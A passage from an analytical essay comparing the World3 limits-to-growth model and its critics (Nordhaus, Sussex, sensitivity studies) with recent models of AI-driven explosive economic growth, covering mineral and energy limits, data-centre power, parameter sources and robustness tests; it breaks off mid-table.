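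Suppose data centres take two years to build, companies order enough to double capacity every year, and demand then stops growing without warning. For every data centre in use, three more are under construction, so capacity will quadruple even if nobody places another order. If capacity had been growing by 4% a year, the same two-year delay would leave it only 8% too high. Companies can cancel some orders, at a cost, but they have to repay their loans either way.

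GATE's basic version cannot produce this kind of overshoot, because its planner has perfect foresight. Wossnig's model cannot either, because it has no credit and no forecasts that could prove wrong. On a graph, an AI boom that overshot and then contracted would look rather like World3's standard run, but over a few years instead of a century. The data centres and the knowledge gained in building them would still be there afterwards, unlike the minerals used up in World3.

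## Physical limits: minerals then, energy and chips now

World3 treats all minerals and fuels, from coal and oil to diamonds and building stone, as a single generic substance, as American Scientist points out. The unit is the amount an average person used in 1970, so the assumed 250-year supply for 3.5 billion people comes to nearly 900 billion units. Nobody can measure such a stock directly. Meadows and colleagues compared it with known reserves of 19 minerals and fuels, which ranged from 11 years of 1970 use for gold to 2,300 years for coal. They called their assumption optimistic because only coal and chromium exceeded 250 years.

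The scientist Vaclav Smil, in a passage that EncycloReader reprints, objected to lumping resources into a single variable. Liquid oil is fairly limited but has many substitutes, while phosphate rock deposits are immense but have none, so one variable cannot represent both. Lumping also has two opposite effects on the forecast. Plentiful coal in effect substitutes for scarce mercury, so no single shortage ever stops industry. But all the resources become scarce at the same time, and nothing outside the combined stock can replace them.

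The MIT team had modelled one mineral, chromium, in more detail, including ore grades, mining technology, prices and substitution. The model starts with enough chromium to last 400 years at constant use. The price stays low for decades because better technology makes poorer ores usable, then climbs steeply, so buyers use less and switch to other metals. After 125 years the last 5% of the supply costs too much to mine, and doubling the reserves delays this only until year 145. Industry need not collapse when chromium runs out, because other metals have taken its place.

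### Reserves and resources

The International Copper Association, an industry body, defines reserves as deposits that someone has found, assessed and judged profitable to mine. Resources are much larger, and include reserves, known deposits that might become profitable, and deposits that geologists expect to find. A mining company has little reason to pay to assess a deposit that it will not mine for fifty years, so reserves are more like a shop's inventory than a measure of what exists.

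Copper shows the difference. The 1972 table listed reserves of 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at constant use, 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year, and 48 years with the same growth but five times the reserves. According to the International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper*, miners extracted 396 million tonnes between 2000 and 2022, more than the table's total, and reserves still grew. Since 1960, reserves have averaged about 38 years of use. The United States Geological Survey's *How much copper has been found in the world?* puts all the copper ever produced at 700 million tonnes, with 2.1 billion more in identified deposits and perhaps 3.5 billion undiscovered.

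Demand also grew more slowly than the 1972 table projected. At 4.6% a year, copper use would have reached about 80 million tons by 2020. The International Copper Association puts actual use that year at 28 million tons, part of which came from recycling.

Oil followed the same pattern. Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer who defends Meadows and colleagues, notes that their table gave oil 31 years, and that the reserves companies declared in 2000 equalled about 40 years' supply. He argues that neither number was a forecast of when oil would run out. He is right about the table, but for the same reason it could not show that a 250-year supply was optimistic.

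### Prices and the Simon-Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher ten years later, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the price was lower. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five prices fell after adjusting for inflation. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

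The bet covered only one decade, and its outcome depended on which one. Economists who later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of them. Nordhaus divided longer US price series by wages to measure how many hours of work it takes to buy a ton of material. On this measure, oil and coal became at least five times cheaper between 1880 and 1970, and copper, iron, lead and zinc fell by roughly 2% a year over a century. Around 1970 the decline stopped for most materials. Nearly all prices fell again in the 1980s, but Nordhaus warned against giving that decade much weight because the business cycle had probably affected it.

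Dividing prices by wages also favours the optimists. If wages rise 2% a year faster than other prices, a metal whose price keeps up with inflation looks 2% cheaper every year. Still, a century of falling prices is better evidence than a ten-year bet. Prices fell partly because miners became more productive even as they worked poorer ores. Output per hour in American copper mining rose by 6% a year from 1973 to 1989, compared with 0.7% in the wider economy. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5% a year, so better technology did not offset depletion in every industry.

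### Was pollution the tighter limit?

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* often reply that the book was right about the danger even if it was wrong about the minerals. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resource stock in their model, pollution ended growth instead. The world has since found far more copper and oil than the 1972 table listed, while carbon dioxide has kept accumulating. Meadows and colleagues noted that the carbon dioxide concentration was rising by about 0.2% a year and hoped that nuclear power would stop the rise before it measurably affected the climate. Since 1970 the concentration has risen by about 0.5% a year, from roughly 325 to 425 parts per million, and the climate has warmed measurably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the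 limits that earth scientists propose for how far people can safely disturb the environment.

This is a strong point about limits in general but a weaker one about World3, whose pollution stock covers only long-lasting toxic substances and which does not model the climate.

Economists had moved in a similar direction by 1992. Nordhaus described a newer view, in which wastes or a lack of political will were more likely than scarce minerals to limit growth. His own estimates at the time did not support this view. He calculated how much each kind of scarcity would lower world output in 2050, compared with a world where resources became no scarcer.

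| Source of the loss | Output lost in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% |
| Land | 3.6% |
| Local pollution | 3.0% |
| Other minerals | 2.0% |
| Climate change | 2.0% |

Together these would reduce annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, which is a slowdown rather than a collapse. But the estimates for pollution assume that damage rises gradually, so they are little evidence about a catastrophic threshold like the one in his fourth lethal condition.

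### Limits on stocks and limits on flows

Copper in the ground is a limited stock, which caps the total people can ever mine, while sunlight is a limited flow, which caps the energy they can collect each year. An economy that reaches the limit of a flow can stay at that level, but one that depends on a stock has to recycle, find a replacement or shrink. Even recycling does not allow endless growth. Meadows and colleagues calculated that if people had recycled all chromium from 1970, growing demand would still have exceeded the supply after 235 years.

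The time needed to reach any of these limits depends mostly on how fast use is growing. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at about 185 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and all latitudes. Over 510 trillion square metres that makes about 94,000 terawatts, or 4,700 times present use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that level in 32 years, since 1.3 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 4,400. (An older estimate of the sunlight, 120,000 terawatts, gives 33 years.)

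Heat is a nearer limit. Meadows and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Only energy from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway adds little extra heat. At a hundred times today's energy use, the waste heat would reach 3.9 watts per square metre, about the same as the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

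The table gives the time to reach each of these levels from today, starting from 5.6 billion tonnes of remaining copper and use of 28 million tonnes a year.

| Yearly growth in use | All remaining copper used | Waste heat matches doubled carbon dioxide | Energy use equals all sunlight at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81 years | 233 years | 427 years |
| 5.4% | 46 years | 88 years | 161 years |
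| 10% | 31 years | 48 years | 89 years |
| 30% | 15 years | 18 years | 32 years |

The first two growth rates are historical. According to Resilience, a website about sustainability, world energy production grew by 5.4% a year from 1960 to 1972 and has grown by about 2% a year since.

Output can grow faster than energy use, but so far the difference has been small. World output has grown by about 3% a year and energy use by 2%, so the energy needed per unit of output has fallen by about 1% a year. Improvement at that rate would give an economy growing by 30% a year little more than one extra year before it needed all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

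These final limits leave room for a burst of explosive growth. Ten years at 30% would multiply energy use by 14, to about 280 terawatts, and the waste heat would be about a seventh of the level in the table. The source of the energy matters more, because on today's mix of fuels the same ten years would release about 2,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than all the fossil fuels burned so far have released. Building the supply would also be hard, since the first year alone would require 6 more terawatts, over one and a half times the world's current average electricity generation.

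### Power, chips and construction

AI itself starts from a much smaller base. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 by 2030, which is growth of roughly 15% a year. If their use grew 30% a year from 2024, data centres would need about a fifth of today's electricity after ten years. AI could therefore grow explosively for a while by taking a larger share of existing supply, which the whole economy cannot do.

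The current limit is how fast companies can build. The agency estimated that delays in connecting to the grid put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. These are also limits on flows, but unlike the supply of sunlight, they can be raised with investment.

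The largest training runs add to the demand. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that a leading run in 2030 could use 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, but only about 200 times as much power. Llama's run drew about 27 megawatts, so the 2030 run would draw about 5.4 gigawatts, the output of five large nuclear reactors. Better hardware and simpler arithmetic would cut the power needed eightfold, and training for three times as long would account for the rest of the saving. Because the longer run would lower the power draw without saving energy, total energy use would still rise more than 600-fold.

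Bhardwaj and colleagues report that one chip plant can use 37 million litres of highly purified water a day, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, may use as much electricity as New Zealand by 2030. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have kept building since, so the figures are better evidence of the kinds of delay involved than of the current limit.

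The growth models mostly leave out these limits. GATE is an exception, since it includes an extra cost for building quickly and an optional fixed input, but Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition has no term for energy, land or materials. O'Neill and colleagues criticise macroeconomic models of AI more broadly for focusing on automating labour and leaving out environmental effects.

In Nordhaus's example, land and natural resources earn 20% of income. If their supply cannot grow, machines can do all the work, and σ is 1, output grows five times as fast as technology in the long run. Growth of 30% a year then needs technology to improve by 6% a year, several times the historical 1% to 2%. If land and resources are essential, technology has to improve by 30% a year. Automated research might manage 6%, but 30% is far harder, and no amount of extra machinery would make up the shortfall.

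### AI in limits-to-growth models

Some researchers have begun to apply system dynamics to AI directly. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew causal loop diagrams, which show, without equations, which quantities affect which others. Their main diagram has six reinforcing loops, in which better models attract investment, competitors spend to keep up, publicity draws in more money, and new chips and data centres allow larger models. The only balancing loop is the diminishing gains from making models larger. The diagram includes damage to the environment and to society, but this damage does not slow growth because nobody makes the companies pay for it.

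The count of six loops against one shows little, since one strong loop can outweigh six weak ones. The paper relies on evidence from 2024 for two of its barriers, diminishing returns and a shortage of training data, and AI systems have improved very quickly since then. Its account of energy is more useful. It describes new power stations as a temporary fix that makes the industry more dependent on energy and distracts it from "frugal AI", meaning smaller and more efficient systems. An economist would see the same power stations as an ordinary response to scarcity. The diagram leaves out what the stations run on, which matters because gas plants deplete a stock of fuel and add carbon dioxide to the air, while solar panels collect a flow of energy that isn't depleted by use.

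Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, added AI to World3-03, the 2004 version of the model. They first tried to build a separate AI sector, but it needed too much data, so they included AI only in the pollution sector. A share of industrial output goes to AI, and the model multiplies that spending by the carbon emissions and electronic waste per unit of spending, both of which fall over time as technology improves. It then adds the result to the pollution from industry and farming. They compared the run that included AI with the standard run.

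| Year | Pollution, compared with the standard run | Ecological footprint, compared with the standard run |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | 0% |
| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

The ecological footprint here is the land needed for crops, cities and absorbing pollution. With AI, pollution peaks later and 4% higher, then falls more slowly. The large percentages late in the century partly reflect how little pollution remains in the standard run after the simulated economy has collapsed.

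The result could only have gone in this direction, because Guliyeva and colleagues added a source of pollution and changed nothing else. In their version, AI produces no goods, discovers no cleaner technology and uses up no minerals. The size of AI is tied to an industrial sector that shrinks during the century, so the run cannot represent explosive growth. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since they say that any of their AI numbers could shift tenfold, and they call the work a proof of concept. They also had to convert carbon dioxide into the units of a pollution stock designed for long-lasting poisons.

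To test AI growth against physical limits, a model would need AI to raise industrial output, and that output to fund more AI while using up minerals and energy. Guliyeva and colleagues list most of this as future work, along with scenarios for rapid scaling, regulated growth and stagnation. Such a model would combine GATE's reinforcing loop with World3's stocks, and its results would depend heavily on how quickly AI cut the resources needed per unit of output.

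O'Neill and colleagues expect that AI would not cut the resources needed per unit of output fast enough. They argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because efficiency gains make production cheaper and so lead people to produce and consume more. They do not model this, but simple arithmetic supports part of the worry. If output grows by 3% a year, the resources needed per unit have to fall by about 3% a year to keep total resource use constant. If output grows by 30% a year, they have to fall by 23% a year, whereas energy use per unit has fallen by about 1% a year in recent decades.

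They propose caps on resource use, including limits on the energy that data centres may consume and "compute budgets" for AI. Such a cap is a limit on a flow, set by governments, and in a growth model it would act like an input in fixed supply. It would constrain growth long before sunlight or waste heat did, but only if the countries competing to build AI all enforced it.

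## Where the numbers in the models come from

World3's 250-year supply of resources and the β of 0.2 for computer chips both needed a source. In December 1973 Nordhaus accused Forrester of having no data behind his numbers. Nordhaus's article in the *Economic Journal*, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", played on the title of "Measurement without Theory", a well-known 1947 essay in which the economist Tjalling Koopmans had accused colleagues of measuring without a theory.

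World2 had 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships. Nordhaus wrote, as Resilience quotes him, that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies. He told Oltmans that until someone tested the model, it could just as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars. For comparison, he described his work with James Tobin, another Yale economist, on population, resources and growth, which used models of one or two equations fitted to American data.

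His most important objection, in his view, was to how the model treats births. On his reading, population in World2 grows faster as people get richer, so every gain in living standards goes to feeding more people. He said almost every empirical study had found the reverse. When he ran a simplified version of World2 with a constant or slowly shrinking population, people became richer than any society has ever been. He also objected that output per unit of input never improves in the model, although the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison had found it rising 1.5% to 3% a year over the previous century.

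Nordhaus also objected to the form of an equation in World2, arguing that doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple iron output, when one would expect it to double. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who wrote the Resilience article in Forrester's defence, replies that the model's other equations modify this result and restore the right proportion. That could be true, but he doesn't say which equation does this.

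### World2 or World3?

Nordhaus criticized both models but could examine only World2. He told Oltmans that he was referring mainly to World2 because the other model was not yet generally available.

| Nordhaus's charge | World2 | World3 |
|---|---|---|
| The modellers used no data | Forrester's book cites no studies, by Nordhaus's account | The team used statistics from many countries |
| Population growth rises with income | Forrester disputed this reading | Desired family size falls as income rises, after a delay |
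| Technology never improves | Forrester counted knowledge as part of capital | It improves only when the modellers change a number |

Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, a hostile review from the political left, describes how the MIT team related each country's income per person to its birth and death rates and to its use of food, energy and minerals. So the charge that World3 used no data does not hold. By 1992 Nordhaus had softened the charge, writing that the team had not estimated its equations statistically but seemed to have calibrated some of them, such as the population equation, to the available data.

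World3 includes a demographic transition, and its economy collapsed even in the run that held population constant. So he was wrong about World3 when he wrote in 1975 that ignoring the transition was "the essential reason" for the pessimism of both Forrester and Meadows.

Nordhaus rightly complained about World3's definitions, which matched neither national accounts nor the usual terms of economics. *Beyond the Limits* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year, and claimed that this could provide the material comforts of the average European in 1990. Average income in the rich countries that year was $20,170, or 58 times as much. After Dennis Meadows explained that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, Nordhaus converted it to about $1,900 of income in 1990 dollars, which was still too low by a factor of 11. Some of the remaining gap may come from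 comparing goods with an economy that also produces services. Readers of the book could not work that out, but anyone can check a growth model's starting income against official statistics.

### Forrester's defence

In his interview with Oltmans, Forrester said that every point in Nordhaus's review rested on an error. He said Nordhaus had confused a function with its derivative, read variables in the wrong units, and attributed variables to the book that were not in it. A later re-examination by Myrtveit, which Bardi cites, supported the reply by Forrester and colleagues that the complete model fits the data on births. However, the fit is only qualitative. The simulated birth rate curve has roughly the right shape, but a model can produce that shape for the wrong reasons.

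Forrester also had a different idea of what counts as data, and thought the most important input to a model was descriptive. People who work in a company or a city know a great deal about the pressures on those around them, and most of what they know about each part is correct. They go wrong in working out what the parts do together, which a computer can do for them. He wanted models to include psychological and social influences too. For these, the modeller picks a scale, which may be arbitrary, ties it to real situations and uses it consistently.

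Forrester gave the main reason for including unmeasured influences in *Industrial Dynamics*, his 1961 book on the method. Leaving out an influence because nobody has measured it amounts to setting it to zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. World3's curve for the effect of pollution on life expectancy rests on little data, but few people would defend a model in which pollution never shortens anyone's life.

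This is a good argument for including a relationship, but it doesn't help much in choosing the number. Errors also compound when a model multiplies guesses together. If each of the four factors behind life expectancy in World3 is 10% too low, the result is 34% too low.

System dynamicists also objected to the statistical methods that Nordhaus recommended. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by making the boiler burn more fuel on cold days and less on mild days. A regression of room temperature on fuel use would find no relationship, because this balancing loop holds the temperature constant. A modeller who followed the regression would drop the boiler from the model. Members of Forrester's school argued that the usual significance tests measure whether the data are good enough to estimate an effect, and that modellers wrongly treat them as tests of whether the effect exists.

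They were right about the danger, but economists also knew of it and had developed methods for systems in which variables affect each other. In the thermostat case, a modeller could look for days when the boiler broke down. The World3 modellers had fewer options, since there is only one world economy and it has never run out of resources.

Bardi adds that Isaac Newton also thought of a plausible law of gravitation and then showed that it produced the observed orbits, rather than fitting curves to data. But Newton's law has one constant and gives exact positions for every planet, so a wrong law would soon have failed. World3 has more than 400 numbers and had to match seven decades of smooth growth before 1970, which many different models could do.

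### What estimation can and cannot fix

Nordhaus (1975), in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up*, reviewed a world model from the Bariloche team in Argentina. The team estimated the model's birth and death equations from data on more than 100 countries, and the simulated populations went through a demographic transition without anyone having to assume one. Nordhaus thought this a significant improvement, but he complained that the team reported correlations without standard errors, so nobody could tell how reliable the estimates were.

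The team had also assumed, out of caution, that technology would never improve. Under that assumption, Africa and Asia grew for a while and then declined unless rich countries sent aid. When critics objected, the team instead tried the rate of American productivity growth from 1889 to 1953, and every region quickly met its people's basic needs without aid. The rate of technological improvement, which the modellers had chosen themselves, affected the outcome more than the data from more than 100 countries did.

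Nordhaus proposed giving every parameter a probability distribution and calculating the resulting distribution of outcomes. He admitted that this would be too expensive for models with hundreds of parameters, and concluded that they were "simply too big to evaluate". Computing is now cheap enough, and Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws for AI research are a small example of what Nordhaus asked for. But someone still has to choose the width of each distribution, and for an unmeasured quantity that choice is another judgement.

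### Where β comes from

The AI growth models start from a better position because β has a standard definition and we can calculate it from two trends, dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of technology. The number of chip researchers rose eighteenfold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Dividing four by twenty gives the 0.2 in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition.

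When effort grows faster than technology, ideas may be getting harder to find, or additional researchers may be duplicating one another's work. The two trends are not enough to separate these causes, but the explosion condition depends only on their combined effect.

It also has a weakness that more data from the same period would not remove. Every researcher in those trends was a person working in an organisation that grew by a few per cent a year, so we can't tell from the data whether a million copies of one AI system would run into diminishing returns at the same rate. The copies might duplicate more of each other's work because they think alike, or less because they can share everything they learn.

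The evidence for software is thinner. Davidson and colleagues put its β at about 1, and estimates of this kind rest partly on chess engines. Chess engines have numerical ratings, and developers can measure an improvement by playing the new version against the old one thousands of times. AI companies, by contrast, publish little about how much effort goes into their software. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while much of AI research consists of deciding what a better system would be. The uncertainty matters because, with software research fully automated and nothing else, growth explodes if β is 0.9 but not if it is 1.1.

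Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress, which bear more directly on the event they are forecasting, but the record of those trends is only a few years long.

### Automation as measured by ChatGPT

No statistical office records the share of the economy's work that machines do. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to go through the literature, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports. They call this their "heroic measurement".

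Jones and Tonetti first asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that existed in 1950 as well as today. For motor vehicles the list had 100 tasks, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers with equal weights. In the printed instructions for motor vehicles, they tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agriculture version. They mark the draft as preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

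Their finding that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people combines ChatGPT's estimates with official statistics:

1. By ChatGPT's estimates, the share of tasks left to people in private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or 1.7% a year.
2. As workers concentrate on fewer tasks, their productivity rises. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4% a year.
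3. Official data imply that labour-augmenting productivity, the part that acts like having more workers, actually grew by 2.3% a year. The difference, −0.1%, is what remains for people getting better at individual tasks and for every other source of growth.
4. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must account for about 1.3 points.
5. Machines earned about 35% of income. To add 1.3 points overall, they must have improved 1.3 ÷ 0.35 faster than people, which is 3.6 points before rounding.

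Only the first step uses ChatGPT, but every later step depends on its answer. If machines did 75% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, the gap would shrink by more than a third. The method also assumes that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

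The match between the 2.4% in step 2 and the 2.3% in step 3 is not evidence that the calculation is right, because the remainder in step 3 absorbs any mismatch. In Jones and Tonetti's own accounts, the remainder for the computer industry is 9% a year out of total productivity growth of 12.8%, so most of that industry's progress came from something other than automation. Their fast calibration nevertheless takes its 9.5-point gap from this industry and applies it to the whole economy.

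### A number chosen by introspection

The model needs a separate value for each of the two parts of the remainder, but the data don't separate them. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% a year for human improvement after a thought experiment. They asked whether a college graduate today, without a computer, would be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950, and thought probably not.

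The choice has a side effect. If people improve by 0.5% and the total is −0.1%, other influences must be reducing productivity by 0.6% a year. The projections let this drag fade slowly to zero, which raises future growth. The whole acceleration in their slower calibration is from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, so a fading drag of 0.6 points could account for a good part of it. (They do not report how much.)

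Forrester would have approved of using introspection, since it draws on what people know about the parts of a system. Jones and Tonetti also list a value and a source for every parameter, so a critic can see which numbers are measurements.

| Number | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 33% to 42% | Official statistics |
| Share of tasks automated, 1950 and 2023 | 33% and 81% | ChatGPT |
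| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.3 | Published studies of capital and labour |
| Diminishing returns to research (β) | 3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Yearly improvement of people | 0.5% | Introspection |
| Share of tasks that machines never do | 3%, or shrinking to zero, or none | Chosen to illustrate the possibilities |

The sources get weaker down the table, while the last number decides whether growth ever explodes.

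### Curves that run past the data

World3 and Jones and Tonetti's model both contain a curve whose important part lies outside historical experience. (This comparison is an inference that neither set of modellers draws.) In World3, the curve is a table giving the share of capital needed to obtain resources. All of world history up to 1970 lay on its flat part. The modellers had to base the steep part, which causes the collapse, on judgement and on the experience of particular mines and oilfields.

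Jones and Tonetti's curve orders tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and shows how good machines are at each one compared with people. They chose a convenient formula for the curve and set its two main constants to match capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. The data for those years cover the first 81% of tasks. The rest of the curve comes from the formula, including how quickly the last tasks are automated.

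In the slower calibration, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, the curve implies that machines' share of income will eventually be 36%. At that share, growth settles at a high but finite rate. By the paper's formula, growth would explode at a share of 38% or more, and the actual share was already 42% in 2023.

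## How far the results depend on the assumptions

In Jones and Tonetti's slower calibration, a difference of two percentage points of national income separates steady growth from an explosion. Modellers can test how much such margins matter by changing an assumption and rerunning the model. Critics of World3 began doing this within a year of the publication of *The Limits to Growth*, and the same tests work on the AI growth models.

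### Three changes of 10%

In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh changed World3's numbers one at a time to see which mattered most. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) lists nine that stood out, including how much capital industry needs, how many children couples want and how much food land yields. Vermeulen and de Jongh also found that changing three numbers by 10% each from 1975 averted the model's population collapse.

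The three assumptions were the capital needed per unit of industrial output, the share of output that people consume, and the working life of industrial equipment. The helpful changes are almost certainly the ones that slow growth. The table is based on roughly World3's values and the assumption that services and farming take another 20% of output.

| | Original numbers | After changes of 10% |
|---|---|---|
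| Capital needed per unit of yearly output | 3 | 3.3 |
| Share of output consumed | 43% | 47.3% |
| Life of equipment | 14 years | 12.6 years |
| New capital each year, as a share of existing capital | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| Capital that wears out each year | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Growth of industrial capital | 5.2% | 2.0% |

Growth is the small difference between two larger flows, so modest changes to the flows can cut it by more than half. Over 25 years, industrial capital grows 3.5-fold with the original numbers and 1.6-fold with the altered ones.

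Vermeulen and de Jongh thought their result cast doubt on World3's relevance. A year later, Austin and Cottler argued that the output of such a sensitive model is of "little practical interest". But the three numbers can't all have been wrong by 10% in this direction since 1900, because the economy would then have grown too slowly to match the record up to 1970. A change in 1975 is better understood as a change in behaviour, with people investing less and getting less from what they invest. Growth then slows, which is roughly what Meadows and colleagues wanted.

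The result does more to weaken the account in The Limits to Growth of how hard collapse is to avoid. This run took three small adjustments, compared with seven policies for the book's stabilised run. But World3's published runs stop in 2100, so slower growth may only have delayed the collapse until after that year.

### A million random runs

Heath and colleagues asked what the original team could have learned by testing all the numbers together. They rewrote World3 in a modern programming language, checked that it reproduced the published standard run, and gave every number a range of possible values. Where the 1974 volume contained enough data, they calculated the range from the data. Otherwise they chose a standard deviation of 15% to 20% for numbers that rested on intuition or a single source, and 5% to 10% for numbers with three or more sources. They shifted each table function up or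 down without changing its shape. Then they ran the model a million times, drawing every number at random.

The results varied widely. The standard deviation of population reached 0.43 times the 1970 population, or about 1.5 billion people, a fifth of the standard run's peak of 7 billion. In 2030, the middle half of the runs spanned 1.5 billion people and the middle 90% spanned 3.76 billion. The standard deviation, again relative to 1970, reached 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for pollution.

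Heath and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. They base this on percentile lines, which rise and fall together. But each line joins whichever runs hold that rank each year, so it is indirect evidence about the shape of any single run. Their plot of 100 individual runs is more direct evidence, and in it most runs follow the standard run, while two rise slowly to the end without falling.

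Three changes of 10% avert collapse, yet collapse was common in the million runs. The runs varied every number independently, so all three changes rarely occurred together. If each of the three numbers had a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all of them shifted by at least 10% in the helpful direction would be about one in 250. With a standard deviation of 15%, it would be about one in 60. But people choosing a policy could make all three changes on purpose.

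The million runs also all use the same equations. Heath and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". They think such simplifications could cause larger errors than the uncertain numbers do.

### Changing the equations

In 1973, the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit criticized the model's equations in a book published abroad as *Models of Doom*, which included a reply from the MIT team. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) reviews the exchange. The Sussex group added modest, continuing technical progress to the model. Adding it to farming alone moved the limits on food beyond the period simulated, and adding it throughout the model postponed the catastrophes indefinitely.

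The MIT team replied that anyone who puts exponential technologies into a model will get exponential growth out. They thought that societies choose their technologies, and that technology arrives in jumps and after delays, costs money and can do harm. World3 applied improvements in health care and farming automatically. The user had to switch on recycling and pollution control in a chosen year, because the team doubted that everyone who could pay for them would adopt them.

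The MIT team was right that the Sussex result follows from its assumption about technical progress, but the MIT result follows from the opposite assumption. The outcome depends on the rate of progress. If output grows by 4% a year and pollution per unit of output falls by 2% a year, total pollution still doubles about every 35 years, instead of every 18. The Sussex group admitted that critics could call some of its changes over-optimistic, and it thought fusion power was a reasonable breakthrough to expect within 30 years. MacNeil argues that the group demanded precise data from the MIT team while taking technical progress on trust.

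The Sussex group also ran the model backwards from 1900, and the simulated past looked nothing like the real one. Defenders reply that the test is unfair, because balancing loops turn into reinforcing ones when time runs in reverse. They are right about the mathematics. Suppose the gap between the temperature of a cup of coffee and that of the room halves every ten minutes. An error of one degree in the starting temperature shrinks to a 64th of a degree after an hour. Working backwards, an error of a 64th of a degree in the final temperature grows to a whole degree. A fairer test would start the model at an earlier date and run it forwards.

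In a passage headed "Why sensitivity analyses do not matter", Nordhaus argued that the repeated collapses in the MIT team's own tests proved nothing. Doubling the resources or cutting pollution, as the team had done, changes none of his four lethal conditions. When he instead put continuing progress and easy substitution into the equation, the decline reversed once progress exceeded 0.25% a year.

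Random errors in World3's parameters hardly change its general pattern, but changing certain equations reverses it. The model therefore has low parameter sensitivity and high structural sensitivity, and the evidence for its robustness applies only to its parameter values.

Nordhaus also worried that small errors might grow rapidly in a model like World3, but the million runs do not support this. He built a tiny model in which the workforce determines output and output determines the next generation's births. Depending on the values chosen, output grows smoothly, oscillates, or fluctuates without ever repeating itself. In equations of the last kind, an error can double every generation, so an error of one part in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty generations. If World3 behaved like this, even the shape of its curves would be meaningless. But the paths that Heath and colleagues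 plotted spread out gradually and draw closer together after about 2070.

### The explosion condition with other numbers

The AI growth models can be tested in the same two ways. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition that growth explodes once the feedbacks add up to more than 1. The 13% threshold in that condition depends mostly on the low β for hardware. The table, which is not in their paper, shows the threshold recalculated with less favourable numbers.

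| Assumptions | Sum if machines do everything | Share of every sector that triggers an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Davidson and colleagues | 7.48 | 13% |
| β for hardware is 1 instead of 0.2 | 3.48 | 29% |
| β for software is also 2 instead of 1 | 2.98 | 34% |
| Land and natural resources also earn a fifth of income | 2.65 | 38% |

These figures use a labour share of two thirds, except in the last row, which takes the shares from Nordhaus's example (60% for labour and 20% for capital). A labour share of 60% would lower the second and third thresholds by less than a percentage point.

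Full automation is well above the threshold in every row, so within this equation the claim that it would make growth explode is robust. The 13% figure is not, because changing a single number, estimated from human chip researchers, can more than double it. Whether an economy with a fifth of its work automated is close to an explosion therefore depends on which of the first two rows is used.

Nordhaus would object, however, that all four rows keep the equation's form. The condition assumes a σ of 1 between tasks, which lets abundant machine work make up for scarce human work. Suppose instead that σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, and that machines start with half of the labour bill in every sector and take over no further tasks. Their share of the bill then falls as the AI workforce grows, which weakens the feedback.

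| Size of AI workforce (start = 1) | Machines' share of the labour bill | Sum in the explosion condition |
|---|---|---|
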